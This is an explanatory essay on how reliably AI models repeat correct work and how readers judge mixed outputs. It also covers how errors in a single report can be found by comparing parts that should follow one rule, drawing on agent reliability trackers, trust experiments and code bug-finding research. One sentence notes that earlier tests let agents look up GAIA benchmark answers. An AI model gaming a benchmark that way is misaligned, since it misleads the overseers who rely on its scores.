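The measure closest to the question here is outcome consistency. The researchers ran each task five times and calculated the share of successful runs, *p*. Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of:

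(2*p* − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. Two agents could both be 60% accurate and score very differently. If the first always solves the same 60% of the tasks, it scores 1. If the second has a 60% chance of solving each task, it would score 0.04 with many runs. Someone could learn which tasks to give the first agent, but not which of the second agent's results to trust.

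Because an agent that always fails is also perfectly consistent, the score has to be read together with accuracy. The two can be combined to estimate how likely an agent is to solve a task again after solving it once. With five runs per task, outcome consistency *C* and accuracy *A*, the estimate is:

chance of a second success ≈ 1 − 5(1 − *C*) ÷ (16*A*)

The table applies this to four of the fifteen agents in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where Rabanser and colleagues publish their results. The last column is approximate because the published scores average two sets of tasks.

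| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Chance of a second success on the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.85 | 94% |
| Highest overall reliability | 74.6% | 0.83 | 93% |
| Least consistent outcomes | 50.3% | 0.55 | 72% |
| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.80 | 63% |

The least accurate agent has a high consistency score mainly because it keeps failing the same tasks. After it succeeds at a task, it fails more than a third of the repeats. For the two strongest agents in the table, one success is good evidence that they can repeat it.

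These figures come from repeats of an identical task, whereas programmes 1 and 3 are different cases under one rule. An agent that always solves one case and always fails another would score 1 for consistency and still produce an uneven report. The scores therefore don't measure how well success on one case predicts success on another.

### Has reliability risen with capability?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability rose only slightly across the models they tested, which were released between March 2024 and May 2026, while accuracy climbed steadily. Reliability improved moderately on 26 customer-service tasks from a test called τ-bench. It barely improved on the 165 tasks of GAIA, which require open-ended research with web pages and files. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger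 ones, possibly because larger models have more ways of approaching a task.

The published averages support a somewhat more favourable reading, that more capable agents tend to be more reliable, even if the improvement is uneven and small on open-ended tasks. Across the fifteen agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87, but the two scales are not comparable. Robustness is above 0.8 for every agent, which leaves the overall score little room to rise. All six agents with an accuracy above 65% score at least 0.84 for reliability, while the other nine score at most 0.80. The four most accurate agents also have the four highest scores for outcome consistency.

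Older figures for consistency look much worse. *New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the draft, gave a range of 30% to 75%, compared with 0.55 to 0.87 now. The original formula mistakenly gave a score of zero to any task on which the five runs disagreed at all, so in effect it measured the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome. The final version also tests newer models and closes several loopholes through which agents could look up the GAIA answers.

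An agent's own confidence adds little information about which tasks it got right. Recent models are better at estimating their overall success rate, but not consistently better at identifying the tasks they failed. On a measure like the one Amit and colleagues used, where guessing scores 0.5, the highest-scoring agent reached 0.75, and the agent that was most accurate on the tasks scored only 0.54.

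Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that reliability will stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. They accept this for a perfect system, which would also be perfectly consistent. But they think unsupervised agents in high-stakes settings would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being an issue, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level. This is a prediction, not an experimental result.

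Newer agents still have problems with consistency, according to Radar Digital's *ShellBench* (2026), which reports on a November evaluation of 12 models over 53,100 runs. GPT-6 Astra came first, but even the best agents failed nearly four tasks in ten.

### Can do it, usually does it, did it here

A more direct test is whether a model that solves one easy problem also solves others very like it. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Google DeepMind, November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts arranged in families of four. In one prompt, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The prompts are separate queries, but each family tests one narrow skill, which makes this one of the closest current substitutes for testing analogous parts of a single output.

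The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. Each succeeded at least once in every family, so none entirely lacked any of the skills. When they had to succeed consistently across a family, their average fell to 85.8%. Rare chance errors could produce a drop of this size, since a model that is right 97% of the time gets all of four independent attempts right 88.5% of the time. Weaker models had far larger gaps, up to 80 percentage points.

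The results probably overstate how often leading models fail simple tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues built each family around a prompt that at least one of five recent models had failed in four attempts. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so models may fail less often on written rules such as Bayes' rule.

A correct application can support different claims about a model. One is that the model got this case right, which checking the answer establishes for that case only. Another is that the model can apply the rule. A single success is good evidence for this if the answer is hard to reach by luck, by memory or by a wrong rule that happens to fit. A correct figure of 29.6% from unfamiliar inputs is much harder to reach in those ways than a correct yes or no. A later failure doesn't refute the claim, because a model can be able to apply a rule without doing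 so every time.

One correct application is weak evidence that the model usually applies the rule correctly, which is the claim that matters most for the unchecked parts. Suppose "usually" means more than 90% of the time, and that every success rate is again equally likely at the start. The chance that the model usually applies the rule correctly is then 19% after one correct application and 27% after two. After two correct and one wrong, as in the screening report, it is about 5%. A reader who knew nothing else about the model would need to see 28 correct applications and no failures to be 95% sure.

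## How do readers judge a model's skill from a mixed output?

Readers form an impression of the model from the answers they have seen and extend it to the rest. Few calculate how likely the next answer is to be right. In experiments, people accept most wrong answers when nobody points out the errors. When they do learn of an error, they usually change their view less than they should, although a strange mistake can make some of them reluctant to use a good system.

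Most of these experiments show people a series of separate answers. Only the work on visible contradictions looks at errors within one text, and those texts are a paragraph long.

### Predicting one answer from another

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) is the most detailed study of how people generalise from a model's answers, but it is already dated because it covers models from 2023 and earlier. The researchers asked online participants how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a certain question correctly, then showed them how the model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. The researchers use the term "human generalisation function" for the way people turn one observed answer into a belief about another question.

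The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests for language models, on subjects such as law, chemistry and logic puzzles. When the researchers paired questions at random, most people did not change their estimate. So the researchers ran the survey in stages, and after each stage they trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs likely to change people's estimates. They collected 18,972 responses in all.

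For the final test, at least eight people judged each of 492 new pairs, and the majority response counted. Programs had to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1, BERT scored 0.81. A method given only whether the observed answer was right scored 0.60, and GPT-4, given ten examples, scored 0.64. People therefore generalise in a fairly regular way that depends on what the questions are about. The test did not measure how much beliefs would change.

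People changed their minds more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. BERT's predictions showed the same pattern, averaging a 46% chance of a change after wrong answers and 32% after right ones.

One pair of questions resembles the screening report. Both describe footballers who swap positions and ask where one of them ends up. People who saw a correct answer to one question became more confident that the other would be answered correctly, but Llama-2 70B answered only one correctly.

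### Why a better model can mislead more

Vafa and colleagues argue that a more capable model can give worse results if people choose the wrong tasks for it. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user may give the weaker model only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. After seeing the stronger model succeed, the same user may give it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, and it gets only two-thirds right.

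To look for this effect in eight real models, the researchers scored pairs of questions with the formula:

score = *yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

Here *y* is 1 if the model answers the new question correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and *b* is the belief that it will. The weight α sets how much wrong answers matter. Setting α = 1 represents a user who relies on the model when at least 50% sure it will be right, while α = 99 represents a user who needs to be at least 99% sure. The researchers then divided the average score by the highest possible score. The table shows three of the eight models.

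| Model | User needs to be 50% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models when mistakes mattered little and lowest when they mattered most. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can create false confidence.

The reversal is small. With α at 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the model on questions it gets wrong, and the expected confidence on those questions was a little over 60% for both GPT-4 and Alpaca. Because of the division, the score also doesn't reflect how many questions each model gets wrong, and GPT-4 gets fewer wrong. The result suggests that people would trust GPT-4 slightly more where it fails, but not that they would lose more by using it. This part of the study also uses BERT's estimates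 of people's beliefs instead of survey answers.

In a small side experiment on chemistry and logic questions, people predicted other people's answers more reliably than a model's. This fits the argument of Mancoridis and colleagues that exams are a better guide to people than to models. Nobody appears to have repeated the main survey with current models, so the ranking may not hold for them.

### Which errors put people off?

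People seem to expect a model to find the same things hard as they do. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of them and the average person 67%, but the difficulty of a problem for people did not predict whether ChatGPT would solve it. The 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's results still expected it to do worse on harder problems, though the effect was about half as strong as among participants predicting another person's results. Participants lost more confidence when ChatGPT failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard problem than when it solved an easy one.

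This habit can lead people to trust a system with too much. In another experiment, 117 participants repeatedly chose whether a person or an AI should do a task, and learned after each choice whether their pick had succeeded. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both easy and hard tasks, while people succeeded on 78% of the easy tasks and 23% of the hard ones. The best policy was to use the AI only for hard tasks. After 60 rounds, 34% of participants chose the AI for everything when it had a name and appeared to type its answers, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a black box.

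The same habit can also make people reject a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux studied Dewey, a parenting-advice chatbot whose answers are mostly very useful. They showed 905 current or expectant parents real errors that Dewey had made. These answers were all equally useless, but some were more understandable than others. If asked which car seat to buy, a chatbot might make an understandable error by explaining where to install one, or a stranger error by discussing brands of baby food. Among parents who saw the stranger errors, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable ones. Only 1.3% and 3.3%, respectively, went on to use it. The experiment compares two kinds of error, so it doesn't show how many people would reject a chatbot after a single error.

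By this account, readers might forgive the 95% in the screening report more easily than a figure no person would give, because physicians make the same mistake.

A newer experiment found less evidence that errors on easy tasks reduce reliance more than errors on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 American adults watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of $0.50 if it produced the right diagram.

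The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. It was $0.23 when the errors were on easy diagrams and $0.25 when they were on hard ones, but this difference could be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a pattern of errors unlike their own if they can learn it.

The bids also changed little with the number of errors. Someone who cares only about average winnings should bid $0.50 times the chance of success. A fall in that chance from 90% to 50% should lower the bid by 20 cents, but the bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants had to write the instructions to the tool themselves, so doubts about their own skill may explain part of the gap.

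### Beliefs that barely move

People also changed their beliefs too little in an experiment where they learned after every answer whether the AI had been right. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave 240 participants ten grammar tasks, ten travel-planning tasks and ten questions about pictures. The AI was scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on pictures. Participants estimated its chance of being right next time, and on average they moved this estimate about half as far as Bayes' rule requires.

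For example, suppose someone starts with an estimate of 70% and gives it the weight of ten earlier observations. After one error, the estimate should fall to 7 ÷ 11, or about 64%. A participant who updated at the average rate would have lowered it only to about 67%.

In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the data and found that 67.3% of the estimates behind this average did not change at all. Those that did change moved about as far as Bayes' rule requires, but this comparison leaves out the unchanged estimates and so makes people look more responsive than they were. People who left an estimate unchanged may still have learned something, since they may have rounded the number or not bothered to move the slider. The researchers also found that right answers were slightly less likely than errors to change an estimate, after allowing for how surprising each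 result was.

Impressions also carried over between unrelated tasks. Participants whose estimates were 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational response, which seems too strict, because someone who knows little about a system can reasonably take its success at one task as weak evidence about another. But *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they aren't. A reader of a long report may therefore trust its calculations more because its prose is good.

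### When the text contradicts itself

Readers of an ordinary report aren't told which parts are right, so they have to rely on the text. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested 308 American adults under these conditions. Each participant answered eight factual questions with help from an imaginary model called Theta, which was right half the time. Half of its answers came with an explanation, and half came with links to sources. Participants weren't told how often Theta was right or which answers were wrong.

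The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| Theta's answer came with | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation or sources | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources on their own made people agree more with its right answers and less with its wrong ones. People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of people answer correctly without help.

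Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One of Theta's explanations put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two-thirds, but the figures it gave, about 213 million out of 430 million, make the share about half. Participants agreed with the wrong answer in 69.7% of cases when the explanation contradicted itself, 83.3% when it did not, and about 73% when there was no explanation. The contradiction roughly cancelled the extra trust that an explanation brings, but participants still usually agreed with the wrong answer.

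The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so differences between the questions could explain some of the effect. Because none of the explanations for correct answers contained a contradiction, the experiment can't show whether a contradiction would lead people to reject a correct answer.

The screening report contains no such contradiction to warn its readers.

### Do people check less after seeing good work?

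Evidence on how readers check a model's answers is thin and mostly indirect. In the Theta experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, although each had links in four of the eight tasks. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open them. But Kim and colleagues did not vary the quality of Theta's earlier answers, so they could not test whether good earlier answers make people check less.

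Biswas and colleagues come closer, because their participants could answer each question themselves or let the AI do it. Estimating the AI's accuracy 10 points higher raised the odds that a participant would hand over the next decision by about 17–20%. Good results raised those estimates, so they probably also led people to hand over more decisions. But letting an AI answer a question is not quite the same as failing to check a finished document.

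In a three-wave survey reported in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), the share of respondents who believed all of an AI's results on simple problems were correct rose from 22.2% to 47.8%. Each wave had only 19 to 32 respondents, and the question measured respondents' beliefs rather than whether they had checked the results.

None of these experiments shows whether professionals check a model's work less after it has done well. Dreyfuss and Raux cite two 2023 studies in which professionals misjudged AI, but neither result, as they describe it, concerns this question. Access to GPT-4 made consultants less productive when they wrongly thought a task was within its abilities. Good AI predictions did not make radiologists more accurate, because the radiologists gave them the wrong weight.

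### Too much trust or too little?

Studies have found that some readers extend trust from the good parts of an output to the whole, while others dismiss an otherwise sound output because of one mistake. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* describes experiments from 2015 in which people avoided forecasting algorithms after seeing them perform, even when the algorithms had beaten a human forecaster.

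The same paper, *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), also cites an experiment in which unreliable AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident.

People can underrate a system even without rejecting it. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants received an AI's recommendations on whether the answer was "over 21" or "under 21". Its "under 21" recommendations were right 80% of the time, but participants afterwards estimated 58–62%.

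The clearest count of how often people accept a model's wrong answers and reject its right ones comes from a small preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, in which 16 people used ChatGPT to answer questions. Participants ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's first answer in 9 of the 13 cases where it was wrong, and rejected it in only 1 of the 34 cases where it was right.

The evidence doesn't settle whether people more often trust a system too much or too little, partly because the experiments differ in what people knew. The experiments that found people losing trust in a good system had shown them its errors. In the two studies by Kim and colleagues, people had to find the errors themselves, and they mostly accepted the wrong answers. Someone reading the screening report also has to find the error themselves, so they are more likely to believe the 95% than to reject the two correct figures.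 If they discover the mistake, they may trust the rest of the report too little, but none of these experiments measured that in a single document.

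## Can errors be found by comparing parts that should follow the same rule?

Programmers have been finding errors this way for 25 years. *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (Engler, Chen and colleagues, 2001) describes software that compared places in code that should obey the same rule and reported those that differed. It found hundreds of errors in the operating systems Linux and OpenBSD without being given a list of the rules. Researchers have since run similar checks on language models, but mostly between answers to separate queries. Using the idea on a single AI-written report is an adaptation, and most reports have too few comparable parts for the statistical half of the method.

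### Finding bugs without knowing the rules

An operating system has thousands of rules, such as "lock this data before changing it", and programmers write few of them down. Engler and colleagues saw this lack of written rules as the main obstacle to finding bugs, since software can easily check a rule once somebody has stated it. So they inferred the rules from what they call beliefs, the assumptions that a line of code implies.

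A "must belief" is an assumption that has to hold for a line of code to make sense. Dividing by *z*, for example, implies that *z* is not zero. If two related lines imply opposite must beliefs, at least one line is wrong, and a checker can report the error without knowing which one.

A "may" belief could be a coincidence. If a program calls one function and then another, the programmer may have believed that the two belong together, or may have needed both. One case isn't enough to tell which. But if the second call follows the first in 999 of 1,000 places, the exception is probably a mistake.

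The simplest must beliefs concern pointers. A pointer holds the memory address of some data. A null pointer holds no valid address, and an operating system that tries to read data through one usually crashes. One Linux driver contained these steps:

1. Test whether the pointer `card` is null.
2. If it is, print an error message.
3. To fill in the message, read the card's number through `card`.

Step 3 runs only if `card` is null, but it reads through `card`, which implies that `card` is not null. Printing the error message would have crashed the system. A checker can find this contradiction without any information about what the driver does.

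Another driver reversed the steps, reading data through a pointer and testing a few lines later whether the pointer was null. The read is unsafe if the pointer can be null, and the test is pointless if it can't. Programmers had copied this code into twenty places.

The table shows the results for one version of Linux.

| What the code does | Bugs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Finds that a pointer is null, then uses it | 79 | 26 |
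| Uses a pointer, then tests whether it is null | 102 | 4 |
| Tests a pointer whose state is already known | 24 | 10 |

In total, 205 of the 245 alarms (84%) were real bugs. Engler and colleagues were not Linux developers and may have misjudged some cases, but they sent almost all the bugs they found to the developers, who fixed many of them immediately. The counts don't show how many bugs the checker missed.

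Human programmers made some of these errors by following a rule in one place and breaking it in another. A graphics driver requested a block of memory and checked that the request had worked, then requested a second block but checked the first one again. In OpenBSD, most of the security errors came from passing two arguments in the wrong order to functions that copy data safely between a user's program and the system. In each case, the code immediately above the error passed them in the right order.

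Engler and colleagues also compared separate routines that do the same job. Each Linux device has its own routine for writing data. The routine receives an address from a user's program and should never trust that address. Of the routines they compared, 55 treated the address as unsafe and two read from it directly, which opened a security hole. These routines are analogous parts in the strict sense because they must all follow the same rule about the same argument.

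### How many cases does a pattern need?

For may beliefs, the software counts how often a pattern holds and how often it fails, then ranks the exceptions. If the pattern holds in *e* of *n* cases, the score is:

z = (*e*/*n* − 0.9) ÷ √(0.09/*n*)

The formula measures the difference between the observed share of successes and an assumed share of 90%, in standard errors. The 0.09 is 0.9 × 0.1. A high score means the pattern is probably a real rule, so its few exceptions are probably errors.

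| Pattern holds in | Share | z |
|---|---|---|
| 999 of 1,000 cases | 99.9% | 10.4 |
| 19 of 20 cases | 95% | 0.75 |
| 3 of 4 cases | 75% | −1.0 |
| 2 of 3 cases | 67% | −1.3 |

Engler, Chelf and colleagues point out in their lecture slides, *How to find lots of bugs in real code*, that ranking patterns by the plain percentage of cases in which they hold would be misleading. A pattern that occurs once and holds once scores 100%, ahead of one that holds 999 times in 1,000. They also warn against treating every pattern above some cutoff as a rule, because the results depend too much on where the cutoff lies. They recommend that a person instead start with the highest-ranked alarms and stop when too many turn out to be false.

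The ranking worked well on code. One checker looked for functions whose results programmers nearly always test for failure, then flagged the places where they had not. It found 195 bugs in Linux and OpenBSD, with 37 false alarms. Two other checkers each found 23 errors, with 11 false alarms each. One looked for programs that use memory after releasing it, and the other checked calls that belong in pairs.

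The comparison also revealed an error that the researchers had not known to look for. One Linux function reports failure by returning an error code encoded as a memory address, so its callers need a special test. One caller tested for null instead, and after a failure it would have overwritten arbitrary memory. The software had no information about this convention, but it flagged the function because callers treated its result in different ways.

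A single AI output rarely has enough analogous parts for this kind of ranking. If one part out of *n* breaks the pattern, z is above zero only when *n* is greater than 10, and it reaches 2 only at 55 parts. The screening report scores −1.3, so its two correct calculations are too few to establish a pattern that the third could break. The formula's 90% is an assumption. Lowering it would raise the scores, but even at 50% the screening report would score only 0.58.

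A report on 300 programmes with one wrong answer would score 5.6. With 30 wrong answers, it would score zero, even though every exception would still be an error, so the ranking works best for a model that rarely fails.

For must beliefs, by contrast, two conflicting cases are enough to prove an error. The screening report contains no such conflict because it doesn't include the rule behind its answers. Someone requesting a report can ask the model to write out the rule and the working beside each answer. An answer of 95% for programme 3 would then conflict either with the working beside it or with the stated rule.

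Monperrus and Mezini (2013), in *Detecting Missing Method Calls As Violations of the Majority Rule*, adapted the majority idea to steps that a programmer has forgotten. For each piece of code, they count the comparable pieces that perform exactly the same steps (*E*, which includes the piece itself) and those that perform the same steps plus one more (*A*). The score is:

strangeness = 1 − *E* ÷ (*E* + *A*)

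A piece of code that lacks one step found in 99 similar pieces scores 0.99. A piece with nothing comparable scores 0, because being unique is not suspicious in itself. If ignoring prevalence counts as one missing step, programme 3 scores 0.67 because the two other programmes include that step. But 100 cases without a step would get the same score when compared with 200 that include it, so the measure can be calculated for a short report but doesn't protect against coincidence.

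### How often is the odd one out wrong?

Programmers often copy a piece of code and adapt it, which leaves near-duplicates that may or may not need to stay alike. *Do Code Clones Matter?* (Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2009) tested whether differences between such copies point to errors. The study examined five systems in daily use, four at insurance companies and one at a university. Its software ignored variable names and constant values, then looked for passages that matched except for a few statements.

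"Do Code Clones Matter?" found 724 groups of near-duplicate code with real differences between the copies. The systems' developers reviewed each group and judged that the difference was unintentional in 203 of them (28%). Of those 203 groups, 107 contained a fault, which is about half of the unintentional cases and 15% of all the groups. In one group, only one of the two copies tested for null.

The 15% figure is probably a little low. The researchers counted doubtful cases as intentional and harmless, and nobody looked for faults among the intentional differences. The developers of one old system also rated only 68 of its 151 groups, but the published percentages appear to count all 151. About 17% of the groups that developers rated would have a fault.

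Of the 107 faults, 17 could crash the system or lose data, 44 produced wrong behaviour that users could see, and 46 had effects that users would not notice. Most of the differences the method flagged were harmless, but asking whether anybody intended a difference raised the share of faults from about one in seven to one in two. The reader of an AI report has no developer to ask, so they have to judge whether something about the case justifies the difference.

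A later study, *On the Relationship of Inconsistent Software Clones and Faults* (Wagner, Abdulkhaleq and colleagues, 2016), counted only faults that developers had already documented in three systems at a German engineering company. It reports that 17% of the inconsistent groups contained a fault, but its published counts don't seem to match that figure.

| | System A | System B | System C | Total |
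|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent groups | 21 | 21 | 65 | 107 |
| Inconsistent groups with a fault | 7 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Published share | 33% | 5% | 3% | 17% |
| Second row ÷ first row | 33% | 5% | 3% | 9% |

The four shares should all be calculated by the same rule, but the overall share is not. Dividing 10 by 107 gives 9%, while the published figure is 17%, which matches 10 ÷ 58. The paper gives 58 as its count of all groups with a fault, including those whose copies do not differ in this way. Somebody most likely divided by the wrong total. Checking whether the overall share lies between the lowest and highest shares of the three systems would have missed the error, because 17% is within that range.

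The corrected share counts only documented faults, so it does not show that differences matter less than Juergens and colleagues found. The rate also depends on how carefully a team keeps track of its copies. In system A, whose project leader reported paying no particular attention to copies, a third of the inconsistent groups had a documented fault, compared with 5% and 3% in the other two systems. Wagner and colleagues cite another study in which only 1–4% of inconsistent changes introduced faults.

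Their results also show that the part that differs may be the one somebody has corrected. In 48 groups, the copies matched except for names and contained a documented fault. After the developers repaired the fault, the copies in all 48 groups differed and had no further documented faults. A comparison can therefore direct a reader to a difference but can't show which version is right.

### Checks when nobody knows the right answer

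*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies the same reasoning to models whose answers people cannot verify. A person may not know whether Argentina will win a World Cup, but can still see that a model is inconsistent if it gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning and a lower chance of getting through the group stage.

In general, a check consists of a relation *P* between inputs and a relation *Q* that must then hold between the right answers:

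if *P*(x₁, x₂, …) holds, then *Q*(f(x₁), f(x₂), …) must hold

Here *f* is the model. If its answers break *Q*, at least one is wrong, but the check doesn't show which. All the tests use separate queries or evaluations, not parts of one text.

The researchers first tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human. It rates each position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). Some changes to a position should leave the rating the same, such as turning the board when there are no pawns and castling is impossible. The table shows how often the ratings before and after such a change differed by more than a given amount.

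| Change to the position | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board turned or mirrored | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Program's recommended move played | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move played | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| White and Black swapped | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare, but an amateur could recognise them. In one position from a master-level game, the program recommended a move, then cut its estimate of Black's winning chances from 68% to 0% once the move was made. Giving the program eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. When the researchers looked for positions likely to cause trouble instead of sampling at random, they found up to nine times as many failures. A check on a strong system may therefore find no failures only because it tests the wrong cases.

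Language models did much worse at forecasting. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 about future events and counted strong violations, which scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| A record or a running total moves only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
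| Forecasts for two related events obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The researchers take the last row as a sign that complex checks may keep finding errors as models improve. This is plausible, but the rows are hard to compare because 0.2 means something different in each. For an event and its opposite, 0.2 means the total is off by 20 percentage points. For Bayes' rule, the score is the square root of the difference between two products that should be equal, so a difference of just over 0.04 counts as a strong violation.

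Random variation explains little of the inconsistency. Asking the identical question four times produced less than a fifth as many strong violations as rewording it.

The researchers also tested bail decisions, using the criminal records of 1,560 suspects. For each suspect, they created ten variants with a clearly better or worse record and left the other details unchanged. In 78 cases (5%), GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to a variant with a worse record. At least one of the two decisions must be wrong, and we can tell this without knowing the right decision. The rate is much lower than in forecasting, probably because each case has only a few features, which makes a simple rule easier to apply consistently.

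In one test, a smaller model judged whether a country had violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Rewording the fact it weighted most heavily reversed half of its "no violation" verdicts, while rewording a randomly chosen fact changed the verdict only in some borderline cases.

These language models are old, and the rates say little about those of late 2026. The follow-up, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, is more useful for judging the method. It tested ten rules on several newer models and replaced the earlier scores with a common unit, the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's forecasts. If a model gives an event probability *p* and its opposite probability *q*, the guaranteed profit is:

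profit = −2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

This is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 1. For forecasts of 50% and 60% it is 0.01, the smallest value that Paleka and colleagues count as a failure. For forecasts of 89% and 1% it is about 0.06. Both totals are off by 10 percentage points, but the second value is higher because an error of this size matters more for events that are nearly certain or nearly impossible.

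Forecasters that were more consistent also tended to be more accurate. The correlation was above 0.9 for some rules, but consistency on others gave little indication of accuracy. The researchers then built a forecaster that adjusts its answers until they satisfy a chosen rule. It became more consistent on the rules it was adjusted for, but not on the others, and its forecasts did not become more accurate. A consistency check is therefore more informative if nobody has tuned the model to pass it.

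Choosing the right check also matters for the screening report. If one programme has a higher prevalence, a higher sensitivity and a lower false-positive rate than another, people who test positive in it must be more likely to have the disease. Programme 3 meets all three conditions when compared with programme 1, so its answer must be above programme 1's 9.2%. The wrong answer of 95% passes this check, as would the correct answer of 27.9%. Programmes 2 and 3 can't be compared in this way because programme 2 has the higher prevalence but the worse test.

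### Cross-checking the screening report

The methods for code and for separate queries suggest a procedure that a reader could apply to a single report:

1. List every place where the report uses the rule.
2. Write each use in the same form, with the same columns in the same order.
3. Mark any use that differs from the others in a way its inputs don't explain.
4. Settle each marked use against the rule itself, or ask somebody who knows the rule.

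The report doesn't show its calculations, so the common form can contain only the figures it states and simple comparisons between them. Dividing the answer by the prevalence shows how many times more likely the disease is after a positive test than before.

| Programme | Prevalence | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Answer | Answer ÷ prevalence | Answer equals sensitivity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
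| 1 | 1% | 90% | 9% | 9.2% | 9.2 | No |
| 2 | 5% | 80% | 10% | 29.6% | 5.9 | No |
| 3 | 2% | 95% | 5% | 95% | 47.5 | Yes |

Programme 3 stands out in the last two columns. A reader who has never heard of Bayes' rule can see that two answers are far below the test's sensitivity and the third equals it. The 47.5 is weaker evidence of an error because programme 3 has the best test, so a positive result should raise the chance of disease by more there than in the other programmes. The correct figure, 14, would also have been the highest in the column.

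The comparison gives reason to suspect an error but does not prove one. Two cases are far too few to establish the rule by majority, and if all three answers had repeated the sensitivity, none would have stood out. Step 4 confirms the error, since Bayes' rule gives 27.9% for programme 3.

The procedure works only if step 2 includes the feature where the error lies. A table with only the programmes' names and the answers would not show that anything was wrong. A reader who doesn't know the rule may have to try several comparisons, and each one makes it more likely that some part will look odd by chance.

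Direct evidence on AI-written documents is limited. Tan and colleagues describe research on detecting inconsistencies within a single document as limited in general, and most of it concerns contradictions. The story checker that Li and colleagues built uses a similar procedure. It extracts the passages most likely to conflict, with separate instructions for elements such as the timeline, the characters and the rules of the story's world. It then compares the passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory, which Li and colleagues say reduces false alarms. The checker's 55% success rate on planted errors mostly measures how well it finds contradictions, so it is only a rough guide to how often a comparison would find a misapplied formula.

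*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tests models on errors planted in financial documents, some of them longer than 32,000 words. The errors include wrong calculations and inconsistent numbers. To create errors that involve more than one passage, its software groups paragraphs that share numbers or terms, including some far apart. A reader could do the same for step 1 by searching a long report for a recurring term such as "sensitivity" to collect the parts that need comparing.

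### What it costs

Comparing every part with every other part quickly becomes impractical. A report with *n* analogous parts has *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so 20 parts make 190 pairs and 100 parts make 4,950. At one minute per pair, comparing 20 parts would take more than three hours.

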